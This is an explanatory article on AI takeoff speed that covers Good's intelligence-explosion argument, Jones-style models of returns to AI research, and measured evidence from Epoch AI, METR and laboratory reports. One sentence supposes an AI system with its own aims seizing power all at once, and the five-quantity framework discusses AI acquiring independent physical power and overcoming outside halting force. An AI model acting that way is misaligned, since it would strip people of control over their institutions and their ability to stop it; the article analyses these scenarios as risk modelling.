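# What decides whether AI takeoff is gradual or fast: returns to self-improvement, their limits, physical power, outside restraint and research monopoly

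## What AI takeoff is and how its speed is described

AI takeoff is the transition from artificial intelligence (AI) that roughly matches people at intellectual work to AI that far surpasses them. A gradual takeoff would last many years, and a fast one would last months or less. Some people doubt that a takeoff will happen at all. Its length would limit how much time governments, companies and researchers have to notice the change and respond.

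Most definitions of takeoff speed measure the time between roughly the same two points. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a 2026 report from the research organisation RAND by Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, defines it as the time from human-level AI to substantially superhuman systems. Ajeya Cotra, who forecasts AI progress, gives nearly the same definition on her blog Planned Obsolescence, but she finds both points imprecise. It is hard to say how "super" an intelligence is without naming what it should be able to do in the real world.

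### Good's argument

Alan Turing suggested in 1951 that thinking machines would soon "outstrip our feeble powers" (quoted in Muehlhauser 2012, *AI Risk & Opportunity*). *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (1962), by the British mathematician I. J. Good, described how this could happen. Good thought the main problem was to build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. A machine with a baby's latent intelligence would cost many times more, and one with a baby Newton's only a small percentage more than that. People could then educate the machine, teach it how it was built and ask it to design a larger and more economical one. At that stage, which he guessed would come in 1978, there would "unquestionably be an explosive development in science", by which he meant progress far faster than any before.

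Good gave the argument its best-known form in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses every intellectual activity of any person, however clever. Designing machines is one of those activities, so he argued that such a machine could design even better machines, and "there would then unquestionably be an 'intelligence explosion'". History of Information's *Irving John Good Originates the Concept of the Technological Singularity* traces the later idea of a technological singularity to this passage.

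"Unquestionably" is too strong, because the premises establish only that a machine could design a better machine, not how much better, how soon or at what cost. Suppose the first machine designs a successor 50% more capable than itself, that successor designs one 25% more capable, and the gain keeps halving. Every machine designs a better one, but none ever reaches 2.4 times the ability of the first. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) makes the more general objection that there may be no explosion if ideas become harder to find or if a scarce input holds up the loop.

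In 1962, Good accepted that machine intelligence might have an upper limit, though he thought it "odds on" that it did not. An editor of the volume added in brackets that some problems might be so intractable that even a very good artificial intelligence would take a very long time to solve them.

### Growth curves

Whether Good's loop fizzles or explodes depends on the shape of a growth curve. The shape is easiest to see from whether the time a quantity takes to double lengthens, holds steady or shrinks. The table shows four invented cases in which the first doubling takes a year. Ten doublings multiply the starting level by about a thousand.

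| Curve | Time taken by the first four doublings | Time to a thousandfold gain |
|---|---|---|
| Slower than exponential | 12, 24, 36, 48 months | 55 years |
| Exponential | 12, 12, 12, 12 months | 10 years |
| Faster than exponential | 12, 6, 4, 3 months | just under 3 years |
| Towards a vertical asymptote | 12, 6, 3, 1.5 months | just under 2 years |

The bottom two rows both start with doublings of 12 and 6 months but differ after that. With doublings of 12, 6, 4 and 3 months, growth keeps speeding up, but the total time also increases without limit, so the quantity is finite on every future date. With doublings of 12, 6, 3 and 1.5 months, the total time never exceeds 24 months, however many doublings are added. Mathematically, the quantity passes every finite level before the end of the second year. Its graph approaches a vertical line at that date, called an asymptote.

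Cunningham and colleagues use *self-sustaining acceleration* for AI progress that keeps speeding up with no growth in human labour, computing or other outside inputs, and reserve *intelligence explosion* for capability that goes to infinity in finite time. Nothing physical becomes infinite, so if a model predicts infinite capability by some date, at least one of its assumptions must fail before then. Which curve AI follows depends roughly on whether better AI speeds up research more than the growing difficulty of the remaining discoveries slows it down.

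The shape of a growth curve alone does not determine its speed. An exponential that doubles every month grows about a thousandfold in ten months, which is more than any row of the table over that period. A curve can also approach an asymptote slowly: if the first doubling takes a year and each later one takes 99% as long as the one before, the asymptote is a century away. Calling a takeoff "exponential" or "explosive" is therefore a poor substitute for saying how many months it takes.

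### How long takeoff lasts

People who argue about "fast" and "slow" takeoff often conflate four questions: how long takeoff lasts, whether it contains jumps, whether they mean AI's capability or its effect on the world, and whether it happens in one project or many.

In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom classifies takeoffs by how long it takes to get from human-level machine intelligence to superintelligence. A slow takeoff takes decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, and a fast one minutes to days. Along the way he marks a "crossover", which *Superintelligence 6*, a summary of his chapter on speed, describes as the level where most inputs to further growth come from the AI itself.

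Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, defined takeoff speed by economic growth instead. In his 2018 test, takeoff is slow if world output doubles over some complete four-year interval before it first doubles within a single year. An eight-year doubling should likewise come before a two-year one. Output growing at 3% a year doubles in about 23 years, while a four-year doubling requires growth of about 19% a year and a one-year doubling requires 100%. Even a "slow" takeoff in Christiano's sense would therefore involve faster growth in world output than any in recorded history, and it could count as "moderate" in Bostrom's classification.

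AI Impacts' *Precedents for economic n-year doubling before 4n-year doubling* checked the four-to-one line against estimates of past world output. It found only two apparent cases of output doubling in some period without having first doubled within a period four times as long. Output doubled in the thousand years before 3000 BC, though it had never before doubled within four thousand years. It also seems to have doubled between 10,000 and 4000 BC without an earlier doubling within 24,000 years, but the records for that time are sparse. Tom Davidson's *Takeoff speeds report*, which models how AI automates research and the economy, turns the test into a ratio between successive doubling times. Doubling times of 24, 8, 2 and 1 years, for example, would give ratios of 3, 4 and 2. Davidson calls a ratio of 4 or more fast and 2 or less slow. In the data he used, the five doublings since 1913 all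 had ratios below 2. His best guess for AI was a couple of ratios of 3 or 4, followed by ratios slightly below 2.

A third approach measures the time between two milestones in AI itself. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) defines takeoff as the period from a model that automates machine learning engineering to one that surpasses human scientists in every domain. That takes 18 months at full speed, which means a laboratory puts half of its computing into capability research and 5% into safety. Davidson's main measure starts much earlier, when AI could readily automate 20% of intellectual tasks, weighted by what people earn for doing them, and ends at 100%. He estimated that this would take about three years. The two figures do not conflict, because they cover different periods, and neither fits Bostrom's classes without some adjustment to its start and end points.

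### Jumps, effects and the number of projects

A takeoff can be steep without any jumps. Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds* compares this to the face of Mount Everest, which is steep even though each spot is barely higher than the spot a millimetre away. A jump needs a cause, such as a threshold below which a technology does not work at all. Nuclear weapons had such a threshold, because a chain reaction either sustains itself or dies out.

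The term "slow takeoff" is misleading. It has been used for the view that progress will be smooth, but smooth progress may bring powerful AI sooner, because weaker systems would already be helping to build the stronger ones. *“Slow” takeoff is a terrible term for “maybe even faster takeoff, actually”*, an online essay, objects to the term for this reason and favors "smooth" and "sharp" instead.

More of the disagreement probably comes from confusing what AI can do with what it has done to the world. Davidson distinguishes a capabilities takeoff from an impact takeoff, and his growth model shows how much they can diverge. Suppose the number of AI systems able to do any intellectual job rises from 100 billion to a trillion, but nobody builds more factories, cranes or lorries. World output then rises by much less than double, because building a house, for example, takes physical inputs that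 thinking can't replace. Even with an infinite supply of thinking, output in the model stops at about four times its old level unless equipment or technology improves. Someone watching only economic statistics would therefore see a gradual takeoff even if AI capabilities were rising steeply in the laboratory.

Conversely, regulation might keep AI out of the economy for years, until a system with its own aims seized power all at once.

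Cotra suspects that this distinction now explains much of the disagreement over AI risk. She thinks many people who worry little about the risk expect human-level AI soon but expect it to take a very long time to transform the physical world. Sarma and colleagues describe a similar camp of "economic skeptics", who may expect the technology to arrive early but still don't expect economic transformation until the 2040s or later. Cunningham and colleagues also distinguish between kinds of capability. AI might rapidly get better at improving algorithms, where a program can check the result, without getting much better at the messier work that makes up most of an economy.

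The number of leading projects is also separate from takeoff speed. Good wanted there eventually to be a single machine, controlled by the United Nations, and supposed that an American and a Russian machine would agree to merge. Davidson points out that a faster takeoff leaves less time for advances to spread, which makes it more likely, though not certain, that one actor gets far ahead. Several laboratories could advance very quickly together if they learned each other's methods within weeks. Even in a takeoff lasting a decade, one project could pull ahead if its rivals were unable to buy chips.

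### Where AI stands in December 2026

AI has passed people at some kinds of intellectual work and trails them at others, so whether takeoff has started depends on which tasks count. In September 2026, Cunningham and colleagues reviewed what the leading companies had disclosed about AI's part in their own research. Recent models generally beat people given 8 to 40 hours on optimisation problems, but mostly failed at complex debugging. OpenAI reported in July that the share of its research computing devoted to internal coding by AI had grown a hundredfold in six months. Anthropic engineers surveyed for the April release of the Claude Mythos Preview model estimated that AI made them about four times as fast, a figure that Cunningham and colleagues consider very likely too high.

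Outside the laboratories the effect is much weaker, and for now AI's capabilities are well ahead of its effect on economic output. In a 2026 survey of more than 5,000 executives that the same economists cite, nine in ten reported no impact from AI on their firm's productivity or employment over the previous three years.

### Five latent quantities

Models of takeoff predict different speeds largely because they assume different values for five quantities. The *returns to research* are the number of times software efficiency doubles for each doubling of cumulative research effort. Software efficiency is the amount of AI capability that a fixed amount of computing yields. The *ceiling* is the level at which improvement flattens out, and the headroom is the number of doublings left before it. *Independent physical power* is the ability of AI systems to obtain and run energy, chips, factories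 and machines without human labour or consent. *Halting force* is anything outside the development loop that can slow, cap or stop it, such as law, public opposition, loss of finance or war. The *monopoly threshold* is the smallest lead that could let one project take over nearly all frontier AI research, and keep it, at a cost it can bear.

These quantities are latent, meaning that people infer them from a model instead of measuring them directly. Cunningham and colleagues apply the term to research effort, a single number that combines human researchers, AI researchers and the computing used in experiments. The companies, at least, can count staff, chips and spending, but the combined number exists only in the model. Software efficiency is also inferred. Researchers usually estimate it as the gain in capability that is not explained by growth in computing, and the estimates that Cunningham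 and colleagues collected for the whole training process range from 3.5-fold to tenfold a year. Davidson concedes that the capability measures in his report are mostly impossible to measure straightforwardly.

Cunningham and colleagues calculate that self-sustaining acceleration would need each additional point on a standard capability index to raise research productivity by 15%. They estimate the actual gain at about 9%, but that figure relies on a good deal of inference. They took the engineers' fourfold speed-up at face value and spread it over the 16 points that separate a Claude model of February 2025 from a recent one. The 9% is therefore an average over a period in which they think the gain was rising, and they do not rule out that it will pass the threshold soon.

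Conclusions about physical power, halting force and the monopoly threshold require more extrapolation. No AI system has yet run a chip supply chain without people, and no government has tried to stop a takeoff already under way.

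## Returns to self-improvement: the condition for acceleration

Most models of whether better AI can outpace the growing difficulty of research use an equation that the economist Charles Jones devised in the 1990s for whole economies.

### Jones's equation

Jones (1995), in *R&D-Based Models of Economic Growth*, was arguing against growth models in which more researchers should mean faster growth. Industrialised economies didn't fit that prediction: over the twentieth century the number of researchers rose exponentially while growth stayed roughly constant. His alternative, in the notation now common in work on AI, is

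dA/dt = δ × L^λ × A^(1 − β)

Here A is the level of technology, dA/dt is how fast it improves, L is the amount of research labour, and δ is a constant representing each researcher's productivity. In models of AI progress, A usually stands for software efficiency.

The exponent λ (lambda), which is at most 1, accounts for duplicated effort. A factory with twice the inputs can at least double its output, but a second copy of the same idea is worth almost nothing, as Trammell (2026) points out in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*. Doubling the number of researchers doubles the rate of progress if λ = 1, but raises it by only 74% if λ = 0.8.

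The exponent β (beta) measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If the team stays the same, each doubling of A cuts A's percentage growth rate by 29% at β = 0.5 and by half at β = 1. AI research has already used up some of its easy gains, such as removing duplicated text from training data and correcting the balance between the size of a model and the amount of data it learns from (Tadepalli 2026, *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*).

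If β is above zero and the number of researchers stays the same, A's percentage growth rate falls as A rises. To keep A growing at a steady rate, research labour must keep growing, and A then grows λ/β times as fast as labour. For example, if λ/β is 1.6 and the number of researchers doubles every 24 months, A doubles every 15 months. This is why Jones concluded that long-run growth depends on outside factors such as population growth.

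The ratio λ/β is the returns to research, r. Forethought's 2025 report *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* bases r on cumulative research effort. This gives the same number when effort grows at a steady rate, because cumulative effort then grows at that rate too.

### Replacing the researchers with AI

Now suppose AI can do all the work of AI research. The amount of research labour is then the computing available, C, multiplied by how efficiently the software uses it, so L = C × A. If A doubles, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers. Putting this into Jones's equation gives

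dA/dt = δ × C^λ × A^(1 + λ − β)

With computing fixed, everything in front of A is a constant, k, and the equation simplifies to dA/dt = k × A^p, where the growth exponent p is 1 + λ − β. This is Jones's original exponent, 1 − β, plus λ, which is added because a higher A now means more researchers.

Suppose λ = 0.8 and β = 0.5. When A doubles, the number of AI researchers doubles, which alone would make progress 74% faster. But the remaining ideas are harder, which cuts that faster rate by 29%. Growth ends up 23% faster, so the next doubling takes 81% as long. If β were 1, the harder ideas would cut the rate by half, growth would end up 13% slower, and the next doubling would take 15% longer.

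These small changes compound. The table uses invented numbers in which λ is 0.8 and the first doubling of A takes six months.

| β | r = λ/β | p = 1 + λ − β | Second doubling | Tenth doubling | All ten doublings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.6 | 1.3 | 4.9 months | 0.9 months | about 28 months |
| 0.8 | 1 | 1 | 6 months | 6 months | 60 months |
| 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 6.9 months | 21 months | about 121 months |

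Progress accelerates when p is above 1, which happens exactly when λ is greater than β, or equivalently when r is above 1. In the top row, each doubling is shorter than the last by the same proportion, so even an infinite number of them would fit into 32 months. The equation must stop holding before then. It sets no upper limit on progress, and it assumes that each improvement speeds up research immediately, when in reality this takes time. It also assumes that computing is used only to run AI researchers, though laboratories need a great deal of it for experiments.

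Papers on this subject use r for two different quantities. Forethought and Tadepalli use it for the ratio λ/β, or a close variant. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) uses it for 1 + λ − β, which is p in the table. Both quantities pass 1 at the same point, so either can show whether progress accelerates, but confusing them matters a lot when estimating speed. In Jones's model p can never reach 2, while r has no upper limit. If λ is 1, for example, an r of 4 corresponds to a p of only 1.75.

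Knowing r isn't enough to work out the speed of takeoff. If r is 1.6 and the first doubling takes six months, ten doublings take about 24 months when λ is 1 and β is 0.625, but about 39 months when λ is 0.4 and β is 0.25. The difference between λ and β sets the pace of acceleration, and a period of steady growth reveals only their ratio. So someone could estimate r perfectly from past data and still be far off on how many months a takeoff would last.

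### Why full automation does not imply acceleration

The bottom row of the table is a counterexample to Good's argument for an intelligence explosion. In that row, AI does all the research and keeps producing better AI, but each doubling takes longer than the one before.

Forethought makes the same point with an imaginary AI that writes one research paper a month. Two papers are enough to double efficiency, so after two months the same computing power can run two AIs. Suppose the next doubling takes 6 papers and the one after that takes 18. The doublings then take 2, 3 and 4.5 months, and progress slows. If each doubling instead needs only 1.5 times as many papers as the last, they take 2, 1.5 and about 1.1 months, and efficiency in the model becomes infinite after eight months. Doublings come faster only if each one needs less than twice as much work as the last.

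Good's intelligence explosion also requires r to be above 1, and a machine's intelligence doesn't guarantee that. Cunningham and colleagues note that steady progress in industries from agriculture to semiconductors has required ever more research effort, which is a reason for doubt. AI differs because its own progress can supply that effort, but whether it supplies enough is a quantitative question.

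They also distinguish two meanings that "full automation" often blurs, neither of which implies self-sustaining acceleration. Research is *automatable* when AI can make improvements at least as good as those of human researchers, at the same cost. It is *automated* when AI actually does the work, which could come later if companies adopt the technology slowly or regulation delays it.

A fizzle could still be alarming, because handing research over to AI might speed up progress a lot before it began to slow. In one of Forethought's examples, r is 0.7 and software takes a month to double when AI first takes over. The next four doublings take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days. Despite this slowdown, software improves about thirtyfold in a little under a year.

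### When extra researchers stop helping

Jones's equation also treats λ as constant, an assumption that matters more for AI than it did for people. It implies that doubling the number of researchers speeds up progress by the same percentage whether there are a thousand of them or a trillion. Trammell, an economist at the research group Epoch AI, finds this implausible. No number of today's engineers could double a robot factory's productivity in the next ten minutes. They would have to find, install and test improvements, probably several times over, and some of those steps have to wait for others.

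He therefore adds a further input, which he calls parallelization technology. This is whatever allows people or AIs to divide up research, do the parts at the same time and combine the results, such as software for coordinating teams of AI agents. At any moment, progress depends on whichever is scarcer, research labour or the ability to use it in parallel.

The consequences depend on how fast that ability improves. If it keeps up with the supply of AI researchers, r above 1 still means acceleration. If it lags behind them but outpaces technology in general, an explosion still happens, but more slowly. If it improves just fast enough to support exponential growth, automation may raise the growth rate without making it climb indefinitely. In Trammell's model, then, r above 1 no longer guarantees an explosion, though r below 1 still rules one out on fixed inputs.

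New copies of an AI researcher can start with the same knowledge, without years of training, and can share code and experiment logs. Switching from human to AI researchers might therefore bring a big one-off jump in how many can usefully work together. But identical copies have the same blind spots. Trammell suspects that a hundred Einsteins might have advanced quantum mechanics more slowly than one Einstein and one Bohr.

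His basic objection seems right, since a constant λ can't hold at every scale, but nobody knows where it stops holding. Evidence from human research teams is a poor guide to what millions of AI researchers could do. Trammell suggests giving increasingly large groups of AI agents the same well-defined problem for a fixed period, to find the group size at which additional agents mostly repeat one another's work.

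### Adding up the feedback loops

Cunningham and colleagues give a more general condition for acceleration, which does not require λ and β to be constant. It uses elasticities. An elasticity is the percentage by which an output changes when one input rises by 1% and the others stay the same. They draw a diagram of which variables affect which and find every path that leads from software efficiency back to the speed at which it improves. They multiply the elasticities along each of these loops and then add up the products.

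If the total is above 1, a 1% rise in efficiency increases the absolute rate of improvement by more than 1%, so the percentage growth rate also rises and the acceleration sustains itself. At exactly 1, growth is exponential, and below 1, the percentage growth rate falls toward zero.

The Jones model with AI researchers has two feedback loops. In the first, existing technology directly affects the search for new technology, with an elasticity of 1 − β. In the second, it works through labour. A 1% gain in efficiency gives 1% more AI researchers, who make progress λ% faster, so this loop has a strength of λ. The two add up to 1 − β + λ, which is p again. With λ = 0.8 and β = 0.5, the total is 1.3.

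The general form is more useful when AI does only part of the research. Suppose λ and β stay the same, but 1% more efficiency adds only 0.5% to total research effort because people still do much of the work. The loop through labour falls to 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4, and the total drops to 0.9, so progress slows down even though r is still 1.6. Progress would accelerate only if each 1% gain in efficiency added more than 0.625% to research effort.

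Acceleration depends on two numbers besides r, the returns to research: how strongly research effort responds to AI capability and how strongly AI capability responds to software efficiency. The product of all three must be above 1. The 15% threshold that Cunningham and colleagues set for each point on a capability index comes from this formula. They took r to be about 1 and estimated that the index rises about 6.5 points each time efficiency grows 2.7-fold, so each point has to raise research effort by at least 1/6.5, or about 15%.

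Other loops can help, such as AI earning money that pays for more computing, which makes AI better. But when several quantities build up at once, adding the loops together is not quite right, because each quantity also speeds up the others. Suppose a 1% gain in the efficiency of training AI makes that efficiency improve 0.8% faster, and the same is true of the efficiency of running AI. Neither would accelerate alone. But if a 1% gain in either one also makes the other improve 0.3% faster, then when both rise by 1%, each improves 1.1% faster and the pair accelerates. The number to use in place of the simple total is the largest eigenvalue of the table of elasticities, which is 1.1 here.

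*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) works out this condition for an economy where progress in one field of research helps others. In a simple simulation based on trends in AI progress, fully automating software research and just 5% of research in other sectors leads to a growth singularity within six years. Explosive growth is much easier to reach this way than through software alone, but it depends partly on extra output funding extra research, which is slower than changing code.

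The elasticities can also change as self-improvement proceeds, so a total above 1 may produce only a "growth spurt", as Cunningham and colleagues call it. Suppose that training an AI involves two necessary processes, each using half the computing, and AI is good at improving only one of them. Even if AI eliminated the computing needed for that process, overall efficiency would only double, so the feedback loop would be strong at first and then fade to nothing.

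*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* points out that faster-than-exponential growth always leads to a vertical asymptote in an equation of the form dA/dt = k × A^p, but not in some other equations. If dA/dt equals A multiplied by its own logarithm, growth speeds up forever but A stays finite on every date, much as it does with doublings that take 12, 6, 4 and 3 months, and so on. Whether there is an asymptote depends on what happens at every higher level of A, so measurements over a limited range can't settle it without a strong assumption about the shape of the curve. An elasticity above 1 is therefore evidence for an explosion, but weaker evidence than the formula implies.

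### Whether efficiency can stand in for intelligence

One objection to this model is that Good was writing about machines that become more intelligent, while the equation with L = C × A describes machines that need less compute to run. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* concedes this and calls the result an "efficiency explosion", but replies that the model gives a lower bound. AI researchers could also work on making AI more intelligent, and presumably would when that helped more, so progress should be at least as fast as it would be from efficiency gains alone.

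Forethought deals with the objection by putting both kinds of progress on the same scale. It counts an improvement in capability as one doubling of software if it raises AI's intellectual output as much as doubling efficiency would. In practice the two kinds do overlap, because developers can use a more efficient training method to train a bigger and more capable system. But using a single scale assumes that enough quantity can always make up for quality.

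Tadepalli thinks that assumption is wrong for research. He gives the example of Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. Under the standard model, enough first-year computer science students would together do better AI research than Radford, which Tadepalli doesn't believe.

His own model divides research into many tasks. *Capability* is the share of those tasks that AI can do, and *efficiency* is how much work AI does on the tasks it can do per unit of computing. The tasks depend on one another, so doing more of one can't fully make up for doing too little of another.

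Suppose people still have to do 10% of the tasks, and AI does the rest instantly and at no cost. If the tasks can't substitute for one another at all, moving every human researcher onto that 10% makes research at most ten times as fast. With some substitution the limit is higher. For example, it is a hundredfold if the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one task can replace another, is 0.5. Either way, only a smaller human share can raise the limit, however efficient the AI becomes. Greater capability alone isn't enough either, because it spreads the same computing over more tasks without adding any AI labour.

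Progress therefore accelerates in Tadepalli's model only if it meets two conditions, and the one with the lower value eventually determines the pace. The efficiency condition is λ × η / β > 1, where η (eta) is the percentage rise in efficiency that comes with a 1% rise in A. If A is efficiency itself, η is 1 and the left side is the familiar r. The capability condition is λ × μ / ((1 − σ) × β) > 1, where μ (mu) is the percentage by which a 1% rise in A shrinks the share of tasks that only people can do, and σ (sigma) is the elasticity of substitution.

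With λ = 0.8, β = 0.5, η = 1 and σ = 0.5, efficiency passes at 1.6. If each 1% rise in A shrinks the human share by 0.2%, capability scores 0.64 and progress eventually slows. If the share shrinks by 0.4% instead, capability scores 1.28 and progress accelerates indefinitely, even though some tasks always remain for people. So full automation, besides being insufficient for acceleration, is also unnecessary if the human share shrinks fast enough.

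The lower-bound reply therefore works only if AI can already do every research task, as L = C × A assumes. Before that point, efficiency could be improving explosively on the automated tasks while the tasks that still needed people held back research as a whole. Tadepalli's estimates suggest that this is not the most likely way for acceleration to fail, because efficiency looks closer to falling short than capability does.

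Even after full automation, the lower bound applies to the amount of research labour, and more labour may not improve every kind of intelligence. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* notes that current training methods might fail at tasks whose results are hard to score automatically, even with unlimited computing. Tadepalli's model could also underestimate acceleration. It would count superhuman skill at choosing what to research only as greater efficiency at one task, so it leaves out an explosion driven by that skill.

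## Measured returns to AI research

Researchers estimate r by comparing how fast software improved with how fast research effort grew in the years when people did the work. Nobody can observe r under the conditions that matter most, because no laboratory has yet handed all its research to AI while keeping its number of chips fixed.

### Estimates from past progress

Software improvement is easiest to measure when the task stays the same. Forethought cites an OpenAI finding that the computing needed to train an image-recognition system to a fixed standard fell 44-fold between 2012 and 2019, so efficiency doubled about every 16 months. For language models, Epoch AI estimated that efficiency doubled about every 8 months between 2012 and 2023, with a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 14 months. Research effort is harder to measure. Most estimates count people or papers, which treats all researchers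 as equally productive and ignores the growth in computing available to them.

Forethought takes most of its figures for r from Epoch AI, where Ege Erdil, Tamay Besiroglu and Anson Ho published a survey of methods for this kind of estimate in 2024. In image recognition, efficiency doubled about every nine months from 2012 to 2022. Measuring effort by the number of researchers in the field, Epoch arrived at a median estimate of 1.4 for r, with a 90% probability that it was between 0.8 and 2.4. That range includes both a fizzle and an explosion. If AI took over the research and no effort were wasted on duplication, each doubling would take 19% longer than the one before at the bottom of the range, and a third less time at the top.

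Estimates for other kinds of software are just as scattered.

| Field | Central estimate of r |
|---|---|
| Chess engines | 0.8 |
| Linear programming | 1.1 |
| Image recognition | 1.4 |
| Reinforcement learning (use of training data) | 1.6 |
| Solvers for Boolean logic problems | 3.5 |
| Algorithms in general | about 4 |

The last row is Forethought's own rough estimate, calculated by dividing the median rate of improvement across many families of algorithms (28% a year) by the growth in American programming jobs and computer science degrees (about 7% a year). Forethought advises treating this estimate with particular caution. None of the rows covers frontier language models, though Forethought mentions a preliminary analysis in which Epoch estimated that r is at least as high for them as for image recognition.

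Forethought then adjusts the figures by judgement. It raises r, perhaps by a factor of two, because better training methods multiply with gains from fine-tuning and from running models faster. It allows for another factor of two because measures of efficiency miss new capabilities. That gives a best guess of 1 to 4. It then lowers the range to 0.5 to 2, because past researchers had more computing power every year and an AI working on fixed hardware would not. At 0.5, each doubling takes twice as long as the last, and at 2 it takes 29% less time. These adjustments are reasonable, but no data settle their size, and any of them could move r across 1.

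Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill of Epoch AI tried a different measure of effort in 2025, based on one company's staff and computing. OpenAI's spending on computing grew about 3.7-fold a year from late 2022, and its staff about 2.3-fold. They gave computing a weight of two thirds, roughly its share of spending, which makes total effort grow about 3.2-fold a year. Software efficiency grew about threefold a year, so r comes out just under 1. Holding computing fixed would lower the effective r further, by an amount that depends on how well extra researchers can replace experiments.

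This approach includes computing, which headcounts miss, but leaves out what OpenAI learned from others. For example, residual connections are now standard in language models but owe a lot to computer vision research. Research effort at universities has probably grown more slowly than at OpenAI, so including it would raise r again.

### The 15% threshold

Cunningham and colleagues' threshold of 15% more research effort per index point also relies on an r of about 1. They assume that software efficiency triples each year, as do research staff and the computing used for experiments. Since both inputs grow at the same rate, it makes no difference how a laboratory divides its money between them. They ignore growth in the computing that runs AI researchers, because they think its share of spending is still low.

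The index is the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark results into a single score. The other number behind the threshold, 6.5 points for each 2.7-fold gain in efficiency, comes from how training compute affected past models' scores. Cunningham and colleagues assume that a more efficient algorithm has the same effect as more compute.

One point is the gap between Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Opus 4.8, two recent Anthropic models, so switching from the first to the second would have had to make Anthropic's research 15% more productive.

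Their estimate of the actual gain, 9%, comes from comparing Opus 4.8 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which scores 16 points lower. Evidence from early 2025, when Sonnet came out, did not clearly show that AI helped engineers at all, so they attribute the whole fourfold speed-up to those 16 points. The natural logarithm of 4 is 1.39, and dividing by 16 gives just under 0.09 per point. Reaching the threshold over the same 16 points would have taken a speed-up of nearly twelvefold.

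The 9% is probably too high as an average. The fourfold figure comes from a poll of 130 people on Slack, and engineers' labour is only part of what goes into research. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, criticised an earlier Anthropic staff survey for its sample size, framing and coarse questions.

The threshold is also uncertain because it depends on r. The highest estimate of software progress that Cunningham and colleagues collected is tenfold a year. If effort still triples, r is about 2.1 and the threshold falls to 7%, which the 9% would exceed. If software efficiency triples but effort grows fivefold, r falls to about 0.7 and the threshold rises to 23%. Their conclusion that AI progress is not yet accelerating by itself is therefore a reasonable reading of the middle estimates, but it may not hold if software progress is faster.

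They also outline a way to estimate the gain per point without relying on engineers' impressions. Older research on the trade-off between training a better model and running more copies of a worse one implies that an extra point is worth 15% to 30% more AI researchers. To get the effect on total research effort, they multiply this by the share of research spending that goes on running AI researchers. If the share were 10%, each point would add only 1.5% to 3%. Even at the higher value of 30%, the share would have to be half for the gain to reach 15%. Laboratories don't publish the share, and the research on the trade-off dates from 2023, so this is more a rough check on the size of the gain than an estimate.

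### Why the gain per point may be rising

An average over 16 points can hide a steep trend. If each of the first eight points had added 3% and each of the last eight 14%, the average would still be about 9%, but the latest gains would be close to the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues think something like this is happening. They point out that the move from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than the move from GPT-1 to GPT-2, neither of which could do much research.

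OpenAI reported that the share of its research computing used for AI coding rose a hundredfold in six months, which fits this view. The share must have started at 1% or less, since it can't exceed 100%. The rise shows how much OpenAI values AI coding, because it could have used the same chips for experiments, but it doesn't measure how many discoveries the coding produced.

Anthropic's Marina Favaro and Jack Clark gave two other measures in *When AI Builds Itself* (2026), which Cunningham and colleagues summarise. The amount of code each engineer added per day rose about eightfold between 2024 and the second quarter of 2026. In a comparison of research decisions made by AI and by human researchers, Claude Mythos Preview made the better choice 64% of the time in April 2026, compared with 50% for Claude models released in 2025.

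Lines of code are a poor measure of research, but an eightfold rise is hard to dismiss entirely. Thomas Kwa of METR considers the case where other work strictly limits coding. If engineers used to spend half their time on that other work and could not speed it up, even instant coding would at most double their output of useful code. So either AI has sped up much of the other work too, or engineers now produce a good deal of code they would once have thought not worth writing.

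Some evidence also suggests that spending more on AI agents that do research soon stops helping. In a METR experiment that Cunningham and colleagues describe, agents tried to speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model. Human contributors need roughly $2,500 worth of labour for each 1% of speed-up. The agents' first improvements cost less than that, but their progress levelled off after a few thousand dollars per run, apparently because they had already found the easy improvements. A better model might get further before it stalls, but this experiment suggests that running the same model for longer is a weak substitute for using a better one.

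### Trials and surveys

The most careful measurements of AI's effect on programmers show the least benefit, but they are now old. In early 2025, METR had 16 experienced open-source developers work on their own projects and randomly chose which tasks they could use AI for. Tasks took 19% longer with AI (confidence interval 2% to 39%). The developers overestimated AI's benefit by about 40 percentage points.

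In August 2025, METR began a second trial with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks (METR, 2026). The ten developers who had also been in the first trial took 18% less time with AI, and the newcomers took 4% less, but both confidence intervals included zero. METR considers these results unreliable because the trial tended to miss the people and tasks that gained most from AI. Between 30% and 50% of the developers said they had held back some tasks because they did not want to do them without AI. One avoided submitting tasks that would take 20 hours by hand but two with AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, and developers who ran several AI agents at once struggled to say how long any one task had taken. METR thinks the true speed-up was probably larger than its figures.

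In early 2026, METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers about how much AI had increased the speed and value of their work. Speed can increase much more than value. For example, a researcher might use AI to build a dashboard in an hour that would once have taken a week, but nobody would have spent a week on it. The median respondent reported working 3 times as fast but producing only 1.4 to 2 times as much value, depending on the question. On one version of the value question, the median estimate was 1.3 times for March 2025, given retrospectively, and 2 times for March 2026. The median forecast for March 2027 was 2.5 times.

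A doubling in value spread over the same 16 index points is about 4% per point, less than a third of the threshold. This comparison is rough because the respondents were not a sample of laboratory staff. Their estimates may also be too high. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed replied, and METR's own employees, who know how badly developers misjudged AI in the first trial, gave lower answers than any other group. METR looked closely at seven people who claimed gains of tenfold or more on at least two questions. It could inspect the work of two of them and was confident that both had overstated the gain.

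### Anthropic's faster progress in 2026

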